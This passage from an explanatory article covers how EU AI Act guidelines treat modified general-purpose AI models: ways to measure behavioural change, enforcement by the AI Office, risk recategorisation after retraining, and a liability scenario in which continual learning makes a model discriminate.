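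*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, considers measuring the change in behaviour directly, by comparing the original and modified models' abilities or their answers to individual questions. It also considers indirect measures, such as computation and the amount of data. Direct comparison would take more work than adding up computation, but it could detect a small update with a large effect.

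The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Act's enforcement powers over these models took effect on August 2, 2026, and the Commission's AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information three weeks later, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Office relies mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those discussions aren't enough.

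A company below the threshold may still have duties for the product it builds around a model. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out that a modification or a new use can move a system into a stricter risk category. That could happen if a firm retrained its office assistant to screen job applicants.

The guidelines don't deal with liability for harm. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend (2025) imagines a developer whose model doesn't discriminate by race, a software company that retrains it for insurers, and an insurance agent whose daily use gradually makes it discriminate against clients. The agent caused the change but is probably the least able to notice it, while the developer, who has the expertise, no longer controls what the model learns. Wilf-Townsend doesn't say who should pay. Regulators might respond by monitoring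 each customer's copy, which would expose private work to inspection, or by restricting how developers let their models change after release.
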